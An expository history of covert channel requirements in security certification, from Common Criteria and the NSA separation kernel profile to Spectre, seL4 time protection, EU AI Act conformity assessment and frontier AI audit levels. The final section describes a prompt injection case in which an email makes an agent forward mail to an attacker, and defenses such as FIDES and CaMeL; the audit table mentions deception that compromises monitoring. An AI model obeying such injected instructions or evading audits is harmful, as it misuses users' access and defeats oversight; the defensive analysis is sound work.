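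In 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept one another's Common Criteria certificates, and other countries joined later. The arrangement covered only components up to EAL4, as a footnote in the *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update* of June 2005 confirms. Covert channel analysis began at EAL5, so a member government could accept another member's EAL5 certificate as evidence for the EAL4 part of the work without accepting the analysis.

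A separate agreement among European countries covered all seven levels, but the barrier still affected any vendor who hoped to use one evaluation to sell in both Europe and North America. The shared evaluation methodology of 1999 also covered only EAL1 to EAL4, so each national scheme had to decide how to check a covert channel analysis.

### Two systems at EAL5

Some vendors had products certified at higher levels. The XTS-400, a descendant of SCOMP, ran a later version of the STOP operating system and enforced mandatory access control. The US scheme certified it at EAL4 with STOP 6.0.E in 2004 and at EAL5 with STOP 6.1.E in 2005, each time with a few additional components. Both versions conformed to the Labeled Security Protection Profile, which was based on class B1 and required only EAL3.

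The 2005 evaluation included covert channel analysis, and the NSA did additional vulnerability analysis and testing. The level chosen in 2004 had not required covert channel analysis, although the product enforced the same kind of policy. A buyer who specified only the protection profile could have accepted either version. The earlier version may not have been much riskier in practice, because its predecessors had earned B3 ratings, which required the analysis.

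IBM's PR/SM also reached EAL5. It is the built-in software that divides an IBM mainframe into logical partitions, each of which runs its own operating system. It is similar in concept to KVM/370, but it separates partitions from one another instead of enforcing military classifications. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified it on the zSeries 900 in 2003. EAL5 required covert channel analysis (AVA_CCA.1) for the information flow policies in the product's security target.

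If a policy forbids any communication between two partitions, a signal in either direction violates it. PR/SM's administrators could remove one source of leaks, competition for processor time, by permanently assigning processors to a partition. Other partitions then could not use those processors when they were idle, so customers had to choose between sharing and secrecy when they configured the system.

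PR/SM, a product made by an American company, also illustrates the limits of mutual recognition. Germany's European partners could accept the PR/SM certificate at EAL5, but the wider arrangement required the United States to recognize only the components up to EAL4, which did not include covert channel analysis.

### The draft of 2005

The member governments began a major revision of the Common Criteria after several years of complaints about cost and confusing language. The trial version 2.4, Common Criteria (2004), kept covert channel analysis as a separate family, AVA_CCA, but moved most of the guidance on it to an annex. In July 2005 the governments published a draft of version 3.0 for comment, Common Criteria (2005), which no longer included the family.

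The draft put covert channels under general vulnerability analysis, which received the new code AVA_VAN. Under an application note, evaluators were to consider covert channels only if the security target contained an information flow policy or a requirement that one user be unable to observe another's activity (unobservability). According to the note, the analysis required "significant levels of knowledge" of the product and its technology, so it was appropriate only when the evaluation assumed a more capable attacker. The draft did not specify how capable that attacker had to be.

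| Subject | Version 2.3, AVA_CCA | Version 3.0 draft, AVA_VAN |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | The developer; the evaluator tests selected results | The evaluator |
| Method | Informal, systematic or exhaustive, depending on the component | Part of a general search for vulnerabilities, "methodical" at the higher levels |
| Capacity | An estimate for each channel, based on the worst case | No estimate required |
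| Developer's contribution | A written analysis with assumptions and scenarios | The product, ready for testing |
| Conclusion | Whether the results fit the functional requirements | Whether the product resists an attacker of a given strength |

Other parts of the standard still required the developer to supply design documents and, at the higher levels, the source code. The draft also made evaluators responsible for searching for vulnerabilities of all kinds, which developers had done and documented under version 2.

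An independent evaluator had less incentive than the vendor to stop searching, although vendors commonly paid the laboratories that evaluated their products. But the evaluator also knew the product less well and had less time. The search of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years, and an evaluator had to fit any similar search into a review of every other kind of weakness.

Penetration testing was also a poor substitute for a capacity estimate. Like Hu's experiment on fuzzy time, a test gives only a lower bound on a channel's speed. A verdict that a product resists an attacker of moderate ability does not give a site the figure it needs to calculate how long a key would stay secret.

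The draft did widen the subject in one way, by letting evaluators consider hidden signals in a product designed to protect users' privacy from one another. AVA_CCA had applied only to information flow policies.

### The reason for the change

According to the *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update*, the governments' general aims were to remove redundant work, cut activities that contributed little to assurance, and concentrate on those that contributed more. They complained, for instance, that evaluators had to analyze parts of a product that "no security professional would ever bother with".

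They did not explain how covert channel analysis fitted these aims. The update's passage on vulnerability assessment gives reasons for two other mergers but does not mention covert channels. Evaluators no longer needed a separate analysis of the strength of mechanisms such as passwords, because security targets would no longer make a separate claim about it. The search for misleading instructions became part of the requirements for manuals because it extended them. Covert channels appear only in a table at the end, with the remark that the analysis "applies only to TOEs enforcing information-flow-like policies" (a TOE, or target of evaluation, is the product under examination). The table also describes the new vulnerability analysis as including "perhaps" covert channel analysis.

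That remark is a weak reason for abolishing the family, since AVA_CCA already exempted every other product. It does suggest that the drafters saw it as a specialized requirement that few evaluations used. The limit on mutual recognition makes this plausible, because governments had less need for a common requirement when they didn't have to recognize it in each other's certificates. But this is an inference, since the governments published no specific reason in the update or in the forewords to the draft and the final version, and no evidence that the analysis had failed to find important channels.

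The old requirement remained in force during the consultation. Version 2.3, whose assurance requirements appeared in August 2005 as Common Criteria (2005), still contained all three components of AVA_CCA. The draft of version 3.0 extended the shared methodology to EAL5, the first level that had included covert channel analysis. At the same time, the analysis stopped being a separate requirement at that level.

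### What version 3.1 kept

The governments never adopted the version 3.0 draft as it stood. In September 2006 they published version 3.1, whose foreword repeats the draft's general aims (Common Criteria, 2006). They abandoned the draft's rewritten catalog of functional requirements and returned to the structure of version 2, including the four components on illicit information flows, but they did not bring back AVA_CCA.

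A vendor could still promise that its product limited a channel to a stated capacity, or even had no illicit flows, but these promises no longer depended on a covert channel analysis. FDP_IFF.5, which had required an exhaustive search, now required only that the product have an information flow policy.

Version 3.1 also introduced a security architecture description, in which the developer explains, in enough detail for someone to test, how the product protects itself and keeps untrusted programs apart. This did not replace the missing covert channel analysis, because Common Criteria (2006), in its annex on security architecture, defines separation as preventing one program from tampering with another's resources. That definition does not cover two programs that signal to each other through a file lock, since neither tampers with the other's resources.

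The methodology for version 3.1 classed covert channels as monitoring attacks, in which someone learns a secret by observing a product that is working as specified. It said evaluators should test any channels they noticed during their ordinary work. Finding others would generally require the specialized techniques of covert channel analysis, and the methodology referred evaluators to their national scheme's authority for guidance on those techniques.

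## Covert channels in product evaluation since 2006

Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria dropped covert channel analysis as a separate requirement in September 2006. Nine months later, the US government brought it back for one type of product, the separation kernel. A separation kernel is a small operating system that divides a computer into partitions and lets information pass between them only where a fixed configuration permits it. This lets one processor run Secret and Unclassified software side by side.

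The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which was responsible for protecting government systems, set out the new rules in the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (SKPP, 2007). It based the profile on version 2.3 of the Common Criteria, the last to include the old requirement. Drafting had begun in 2003 at the NSA's request, according to *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010).

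### The separation kernel profile

The SKPP required the developer to search systematically for covert channels between partitions and to supply much the same evidence as under the old requirement at EAL6. An NSA evaluator, not a commercial laboratory, then checked the analysis and tested parts of it. The NSA also ran its own penetration tests.

The profile required developers to include the hardware in the evaluation, which the ordinary Common Criteria did not. They had to specify the platform, test the hardware features that the kernel relied on, and include the platform's interfaces in their search for vulnerabilities. They also had to prove that a formal specification of the kernel agreed with a formal model of its security policy, but their search for covert channels did not have to be formal.

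The requirement for covert channel analysis set no maximum rate. If channels remained, the profile relied on an assumption about the software in the partitions. The customer needed enough assurance in each program to outweigh the risk that it would use a covert channel, given the data it could access. The Information Assurance Directorate explained that software capable of exploiting the channels had to be "trusted not to do so".

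Under this assumption, covert channel analysis no longer served part of its original purpose. Anderson's panel had wanted to protect secrets from programs that nobody had examined. A customer of an SKPP product with significant remaining channels had to examine the programs as well, much as Van Vleck had proposed for Multics. That was realistic in an aircraft, where developers already check flight software closely for safety, but it would have been much harder on an office computer.

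### INTEGRITY-178B

The first product to pass was INTEGRITY-178B, a real-time operating system from the California company Green Hills Software. Green Hills Software (2005) announced in August 2005 that the evaluation was under way, almost two years before the NSA published the final profile. The laboratory finished its work in April 2008 and the NSA completed its tests that August, so the process took at least three years.

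The product was well suited to this kind of analysis. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US Common Criteria scheme, describes it in *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) as an operating system with no file system, command prompt or user logins. The evaluated version ran on one model of circuit card with one model of PowerPC processor, and contained no device drivers. Many of the channels that analysts had found in Unix, such as those using the inode table or a directory, could not exist in a kernel without files.

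Some covert channels remained. The kernel could eliminate most of them and reduce the others below any rate the customer wanted, but lower rates meant worse performance. The administrators' guide described this tradeoff only in general terms, without the mathematical relationship between the settings and the remaining capacity, so a customer who needed a specific limit had to do more analysis.

Green Hills had already written a covert channel report containing most of the necessary information, but customers did not normally receive it. The company agreed to help under contract.

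The rating was also hard to interpret. The SKPP had so many requirements of its own that evaluators had to devise methods for checking them, and NIAP stated that the product did not technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level. But NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a later version lists the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness". A buyer who relied on the certificate could easily have thought that the product met all the standard requirements of EAL6.

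### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

That second certificate is dated January 31, 2011. The NSA withdrew the profile the same year, and the sec-certs catalog entry, *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*, lists it as archived on September 1. Green Hills Software describes its system as the only operating system ever certified against the SKPP in its *Security-Critical Overview*.

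According to the official explanation in the NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*, existing evaluations had revealed difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity platforms. The NSA's vulnerability analysts had studied the matter, and one of the three documents the agency cited in support was about separation kernels on ordinary workstations.

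The explanation does not mention covert channels, although the difficulties it lists would have affected their analysis. INTEGRITY-178B ran on a fixed card. A workstation has a more complex processor, a graphics card, several devices that can write directly to memory, and firmware from different suppliers. Manufacturers change these parts often, and each change can open a channel or alter the speed of an old one. The problem of "assurance maintenance" had kept the National Computer Security Center from extending its Ratings Maintenance Program to B2.

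Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German company that sells a rival separation kernel, gave a different account. Quoted in Avionics International's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), he said NIAP considered profiles for EAL5 and above inadequate, partly because the environment where a system is used is important at those levels. SYSGO had an interest in playing down a certificate it did not have. Still, the argument resembles Gligor's point that nobody can judge whether a leak is acceptable without knowing the site.

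NSA (2009) still covered covert channel analysis, along with caches, scheduling and direct memory access, in guidance for engineers who build embedded systems that separate several classification levels. For one scenario, it recommended redesigning the system because no reasonable guidance would provide enough protection. In Europe, work on a profile for separation kernels continued in the certMILS project. *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft*, from that project, reports on how a draft could apply to existing products.

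### Narrow profiles and fixed tests

From 2009, the US scheme moved from assurance levels toward profiles for particular types of product, with the evaluators' tests written out in advance. US officials stated in 2014 that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost. The following year NIAP issued a heavily revised profile for general-purpose operating systems and has since updated it several times, according to the revision history of the *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022).

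This profile concentrates on matters such as encryption, access control, software updates and audit records. Evaluators run the listed tests and look for publicly known vulnerabilities, but they do not have to search for covert channels. The evaluation excludes the hardware, even though the system's security relies on it.

With fixed tests, two laboratories should get the same result, which Gligor had wanted from covert channel searches. A vendor also knows at the outset what the work will involve, which removes much of the uncertainty that drove companies away from the Orange Book. But a fixed test can only check for something its writers already know about. Covert channel analysis was a search for channels specific to one product's design, and a list of tests written for all operating systems cannot replace it.

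In 2014, the members of the Common Criteria recognition arrangement lowered the general limit for accepting one another's certificates from EAL4 to EAL2, but kept it at EAL4 for products that conform to a collaborative protection profile, written by an international group of governments, vendors and laboratories. The new limit made certification at high levels even less useful to vendors selling worldwide.

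The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria did not restore AVA_CCA, the old family of covert channel requirements. It still contains the functional components that let a vendor promise to limit or eliminate "illicit information flows". A profile can also define its own requirements, as one from the NSA did in 2007, but a high EAL does not oblige anyone to do so.

The European Union's scheme, EUCC, has applied in full since February 2025 and also uses the Common Criteria. It has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ mainly in how capable an attacker the evaluators assume. Neither includes a separate covert channel analysis. An evaluator can treat a covert channel as one possible vulnerability among many, but needs a reason to spend time on it. The scheme generally reserves the two most demanding grades of vulnerability testing for a few kinds of product, chiefly smart cards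 and similar devices.

### A control that no baseline selects

Covert channel analysis still appears by name in the US government's rules for whole systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalog of security controls from which agencies choose. Under control SC-31, quoted in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an organization must identify possible covert storage or timing channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Three optional enhancements call for testing whether the channels are exploitable, reducing their bandwidth, and measuring it in the system's operating environment.

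Agencies start with a baseline, a standard selection of controls from the catalog for systems of low, moderate or high impact, and then adjust it. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* does not include SC-31 in any of these three baselines or in its separate privacy baseline. CSF Tools also lists it as absent from the three baselines for industrial control systems.

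The Committee on National Security Systems sets stricter baselines for national security systems, which include those holding classified information. These baselines cover confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, at three levels each. CNSS (2022) does not select SC-31 or any of its enhancements for any of the nine combinations. It also leaves out the controls for a formal policy model and for formal proof that a design corresponds to that model, both of which were central to class A1.

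The same tables show that CNSS considered two other controls more important, since it selects both at all three levels of confidentiality. The first protects against data left behind in shared memory or storage, and does not cover covert channels. The second protects against moving data out across the network boundary. It may catch stolen data leaving an organization, but a monitor at the network boundary cannot detect one program signaling to another through a cache.

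Officials can add SC-31 to a baseline, and the government also publishes overlays, which adjust a baseline for particular kinds of system. CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information center, lists a February 2023 overlay for cross-domain solutions, the devices that pass data between networks of different classifications, of which the Standard Mail Guard was an early example. The general baselines therefore do not settle what builders of these devices must do. For other systems, an official now has to think of covert channel analysis and argue for it.

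### Smart cards

One area of certification does test rigorously for leaks through timing and other physical effects. In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a secret key by measuring how long a device took to use it. Three years later, Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun described how to extract keys from small variations in a device's power consumption. An attacker who holds a bank card has plenty of time to make such measurements.

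Smart card evaluators run the card's encryption many times, record its timing, power use and electromagnetic emissions, and try to recover the key. They score each successful attack by the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it needed. The card passes only if every successful attack requires more than the assumed attacker could manage.

These leaks are side channels, which differ from covert channels in that nobody intends to send anything. The card's legitimate software leaks the secret, so the evaluator does not have to imagine how a Trojan horse might encode a message. The card is also much simpler than an operating system. It has a few functions and secrets and a single chip, which the evaluation covers. European laboratories, manufacturers and certification bodies share a catalog of known attacks and update it as new ones appear.

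The market differs even more. Payment companies lose money when criminals copy cards, and governments worry about forged passports, so both insist on certificates. A manufacturer can sell millions of copies of one evaluated chip. Vendors of B2 and A1 systems had no captive market of this size and could not rely on customers to refuse the cheaper alternative.

Testing for known attacks can miss leaks even in security chips. *EUCLEAK* (2024), by Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab, described a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, which many such chips used. The time taken by one step in making a digital signature depended on a secret value, and an attacker with physical access could use electromagnetic measurements to recover the key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability testing. Those evaluations kept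 out many cruder weaknesses but missed this one, even though the products were small and experts examined them repeatedly.

### The seL4 proof

Researchers did the most complete formal work on information flow, though no rule required it. seL4 is a small operating system kernel developed in Australia. In 2009, its developers proved that its C code does what its formal specification describes. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools.

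*seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) then presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel could keep partitions apart. The theorem is a variant of noninterference that allows for authorized routes. If the configuration lets partition A send data to B, and B to C, information from A may reach C, but only through B. A guard that checks messages between two networks needs this arrangement.

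The theorem applies to all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. It therefore went beyond the design proofs of class A1, came close to the abandoned class A2, and met Boyer and Moore's objection to proving only a design. The information-flow work took only about four more person-years because the team could build on the earlier proof.

The researchers had to change the kernel to make the theorem true. They added a scheduler that gives each partition fixed turns, so that one partition's demand for the processor cannot affect when another runs. The proof assumes that devices do not write directly to memory or interrupt the running partition, and that the compiler, hardware, start-up code and a small amount of assembly code work correctly.

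Within those limits, the proof rules out storage channels through any kernel state that the model includes. It does not cover timing channels, because the model includes neither caches nor the time an operation takes.

Some of the same researchers then measured what the proof did not cover. For *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) collected 2,000 hours of observations on seL4 running on several processors. They studied a channel through the processor cache and a remote attack on the timing of encryption software, and tried several countermeasures. One divided the cache between partitions, and another switched partitions after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so that the receiver would not have a reliable clock.

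Both countermeasures worked well on older processors but less well on newer ones, which do not count events such as completed instructions precisely enough. This imprecision also opened new channels. An evaluator who had approved a countermeasure on one generation of hardware could not have assumed it would work on the next.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of attack, Spectre and Meltdown, that used timing to cross boundaries that nearly all evaluated operating systems relied on. To save time, a modern processor starts executing instructions before it has determined whether they should run, and it discards the results if they should not have. But the discarded instructions may already have brought data into the cache, and a program can find out which data by timing its own memory accesses.

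Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory on many Intel processors. The program tries to read a forbidden byte and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in its own memory to load. The processor eventually rejects the forbidden read and cancels both steps, but the chosen place is now in the cache. The program then times a load from each of the 256 places and identifies the byte from the one that loads quickly. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) reported rates of up to 503 kilobytes per second. That is about 4 million bits per second, or 40,000 times the 100 bits per second that the Orange Book called high.

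Spectre makes another program leak its own data. In the first variant, the attacker supplies an invalid position in a list. The victim's code checks the position and would reject it, but the processor predicts that the check will succeed and briefly reads the memory at that position. In the second variant, the attacker trains the part of the processor that predicts where a program will go next, so that the victim briefly runs the wrong code. Google's researchers used the second variant to read the memory of a host computer from inside a virtual machine.

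The old requirement would have applied to the cache if it had still been in force. Digital Equipment's team found a cache channel during the covert channel analysis of the VAX security kernel, and Wei-Ming Hu described it in *Lattice Scheduling and Covert Channels* (1992). Hu's countermeasure was to empty the cache when the processor switched to a program at another security level, and to schedule programs so that this happened less often. A good analysis at B3, A1 or EAL5 could therefore have found the channel that both attacks use to deliver their results. An analysis at B2 would not have had to find it, because that class did not cover timing channels.

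The rest of each attack would probably have escaped:

| Attack | Reported rate | What the old analysis could have found | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Up to 503 kilobytes per second | The cache channel | The forbidden read, which the processor's manual ruled out |
| Spectre, first variant | About 10 kilobytes per second | The cache channel | The flow past a check that appears to prevent it |
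| Spectre, second variant | About 1.5 kilobytes per second | The cache channel, and perhaps the shared predictor | The use of the predictor to make the victim leak |

Analysts looking for covert channels assume that the sender already has the secret. In Meltdown, a flaw in enforcement lets the program obtain data that the hardware should have kept from it. No operating system vendor could have found that flaw in its own specification or source code. The processor's designers might have found it, but evaluators rarely saw processor designs.

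The first variant of Spectre exposes a weakness in how analysts dealt with false alarms. In the `msgget` example, they could dismiss a reported flow because an access check would always stop one of the two processes. That reasoning is correct if instructions take effect only in the order written. If a processor executes later instructions before the check finishes, some of the dismissed flows can carry information. A more thorough search of the source code would not have helped, because the tools that accounted for access checks had discarded these cases.

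In the second variant, the attacker's influence first travels from an untrusted program to a trusted one. A multilevel policy usually permits information to flow upward, so an analyst using Kemmerer's method would have marked that step as a legal channel. The analyst would have had to notice that the legal flow could be used to create an illegal one in the other direction.

The old countermeasures would have had mixed success. Emptying the cache between programs does nothing against Meltdown, because one program both sends and receives. Inaccurate clocks help somewhat, and browser makers adopted them within days. Mozilla limited one clock available to web pages to a precision of 20 microseconds, a thousandth of the average interval in Hu's fuzzy time.

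Dropping AVA_CCA in 2006 therefore did not let these attacks through, since few of the affected products had ever undergone the analysis, and those that had could have passed it. Keeping the requirement might have helped indirectly. If large buyers had kept asking how fast caches could leak data, processor makers would have had a reason to provide ways of clearing or dividing them, which would have made the later repairs easier.

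### Protecting time

Operating systems have long stopped programs from using each other's memory. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) argued that operating systems should also stop programs from affecting each other's timing, and they built a mechanism for this into seL4. When a processor core switches partitions, the kernel clears the core's own caches and predictors, then waits until a fixed time has passed so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. The mechanism also divides the larger shared cache among the partitions and gives each its own copy of the kernel.

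The kernel can reset only the state that the hardware allows it to, and the team found that common processors do not provide a complete reset. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2021) added an instruction for this purpose to an open-source processor and reported that it closed the timing channels they tested with little overhead. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) proved a time-protection property for a general model of an operating system, though not for seL4's code. The proof extended formal methods to timing channels, which the Orange Book had left to informal methods.

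Time protection does not close covert channels through the memory bus. It works by clearing a resource between turns or by dividing it. Clearing the bus doesn't help because processor cores use it at the same time, and ordinary hardware offers no strict way to divide its capacity. Ge and colleagues therefore left covert channels between cores outside their solution. To close the channel that Gligor described in 1993, an administrator still has to do roughly what he suggested and keep partitions with different labels from running at the same time.

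Commercial processors have continued to leak. In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025) got around Intel's defenses against the second variant of Spectre and read protected memory at 5.6 kilobytes per second. Some of the same researchers then described *VMScape* (2025), in which a customer's virtual machine reads secrets from the software that manages it on the host. The rate on one AMD processor was 32 bytes (256 bits) per second. This is slow by modern standards but more than twice the Orange Book's limit, and fast enough to leak a 64-bit key in a quarter of a second.

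## Formal requirements in AI certification, 2024–2026

In late 2026, the European Union's AI Act relied on documents, tests and management procedures, and did not require mathematical proof that an AI system was safe. A detailed proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models called for formal verification only at its highest level, and only for record-keeping software. Some researchers want safety proofs for AI systems themselves. Others have applied the security labels of the 1970s to AI agents, programs in which a language model can take actions such as sending email.

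### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education and biometric identification. Others are parts of products already covered by EU safety rules. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements.

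According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, which reproduces the text as amended in 2026, providers of most stand-alone systems assess them through an internal procedure, with no outside assessor. Providers of biometric systems may do the same only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organization authorized to assess products. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure the law already prescribes for those products.

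A notified body starts with less access than the evaluators of B2 products, who could read the source code. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can see the training and test data where relevant. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. But it can examine the trained model only after "all other reasonable means" of checking have proved insufficient.

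The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires documentation of the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is designed to optimize, along with signed and dated test reports. It does not require a formal specification or a proof. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare their accuracy figures and, where appropriate, guard against attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no threshold comparable to the Orange Book's 100 bits per second, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

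Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, recounts that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. The delay was one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to July 27, 2026. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

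By October 2026, one of the standards had appeared. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. The contents list of a draft, ELOT's *prEN 18286*, includes management responsibility, staff competence and data management, with one subsection on verification and validation. Such a standard can make a company's work more orderly, but two companies that follow it could still test for quite different properties. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman asked for more openness about how the standards are written.

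General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. The European Parliament's briefing reports that the Commission had not yet requested standards for them. The Commission pointed developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption of compliance.

The Act also exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European equivalents of the agencies that the Orange Book served can therefore buy AI for those purposes without any of these checks.

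### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. As with the old classes, each level gives more confidence than the one below. The levels cover a company's practices as well as its products, and the higher levels cover everything the company does.

| Level | What the auditors can examine | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | What they could still miss |
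|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system from the outside, plus limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several systems in part, with internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | All models in full, with continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
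| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain and say the dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment starting soon.

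Brundage and colleagues mention formal verification only at AAL-4, where it applies to the cryptographic tools that record where models and data came from, not to the models. Class A1 demanded stronger evidence about the same product that a B3 vendor would submit, whereas higher AALs mainly reduce how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company. A proof about one model could not reveal that the company was secretly training another, so Brundage and colleagues have good reason to focus on access and records for this purpose.

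### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most ambitious case for formal requirements comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components:

- a **world model**, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states the property the system must satisfy;
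- a **verifier**, which provides the assurance that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model would describe rainfall, the flow of the river and how quickly the gates move. The specification might require the water to stay below a certain height. The verifier would have to show that the system's decisions keep the water below that height in every situation the model allows, or that the chance of failure is below some limit.

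As with the tiger teams, a failure to find faults in an AI system proves little, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations the system might meet. A proof would cover all the situations in the model, including those that nobody thought to test. The verifier could check each proposed gate setting before the gates moved, without an explanation of how the AI system chose it.

Everything then depends on the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not ask for a complete model of the world. The model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of failure if the model is adequate, and δ the chance that it omits something important. The overall chance of failure is then at most:

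ε + δ

If the verifier proves that ε is one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is inadequate, the overall limit is still slightly above 1 percent. A better proof would reduce only ε. The proof doesn't provide a value for δ, so someone has to estimate it from experience with the dam.

A general-purpose assistant is a much harder case than a dam, for which engineers have decades of measurements and a clear idea of what must not happen. The assistant's effects depend on what people do with its answers, so a world model would have to predict human behavior. The specification would have to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check. A ban on any contribution to an illegal act would prohibit selling someone a map, while a list of forbidden topics would miss harmful advice outside those topics.

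Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent could learn a world model that can also be formally analyzed. It cites research on learned models with measurable error and on agents whose learned behavior improves with a guarantee of safety, but presents the combination as a vision for the next generation of agents. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

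These objections do not rule out a guarantee, which remains plausible for a machine with a narrow task and well-understood surroundings but is much less plausible for the general-purpose models that cause the most concern. A certifier who demanded such a guarantee for every AI system would probably receive proofs about world models too simple to deserve much confidence.

### Old labels on new agents

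Information-flow control for AI agents avoids much of this difficulty because it does not try to specify what the model should do. It addresses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker, and the agent follows it. Like a Trojan horse in a text editor, the email makes the agent misuse the user's access rights.

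Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions or try to filter them out, but neither method works every time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES, which puts the protection outside the model. FIDES attaches a confidentiality label and an integrity label to all the data the agent processes. A confidentiality label can be a list of authorized readers. If the agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result:

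{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Cho} = {Ben}

The integrity label shows whether the data came from a trusted source. Before the agent takes a consequential action, ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy can stop the model from sending mail to an outside address after it has read an untrusted email. The model may still try to follow an attacker's instruction in that email, but the code blocks the action.

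One untrusted email can restrict what an agent may do for the rest of its task, a drawback similar to that of ADEPT-50's high-water mark rule. FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted data in a variable and giving the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the task requires information from the contents, a second model with no access to tools reads them and answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so an attacker may be able to make it false but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

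CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two jobs more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, again with no tools, extracts information from untrusted material. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and enforces the policy whenever the program calls a tool. *CaMeLoT* traces these ideas partly to work by Denning and by Goguen and Meseguer.

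#### Results and costs

Both teams used AgentDojo, a collection of tasks and attacks for testing agents. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack when it had suitable policies. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against FIDES and every other design they tested. With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, the extra machinery reduced performance by 6.3 percent.

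*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while maintaining "comparable task performance". Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67 percent and say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. They attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally dangerous. Their paper is a short proposal from a security company, so these figures deserve some caution, but their complaint about the policy resembles the earlier one about false illegal flows.

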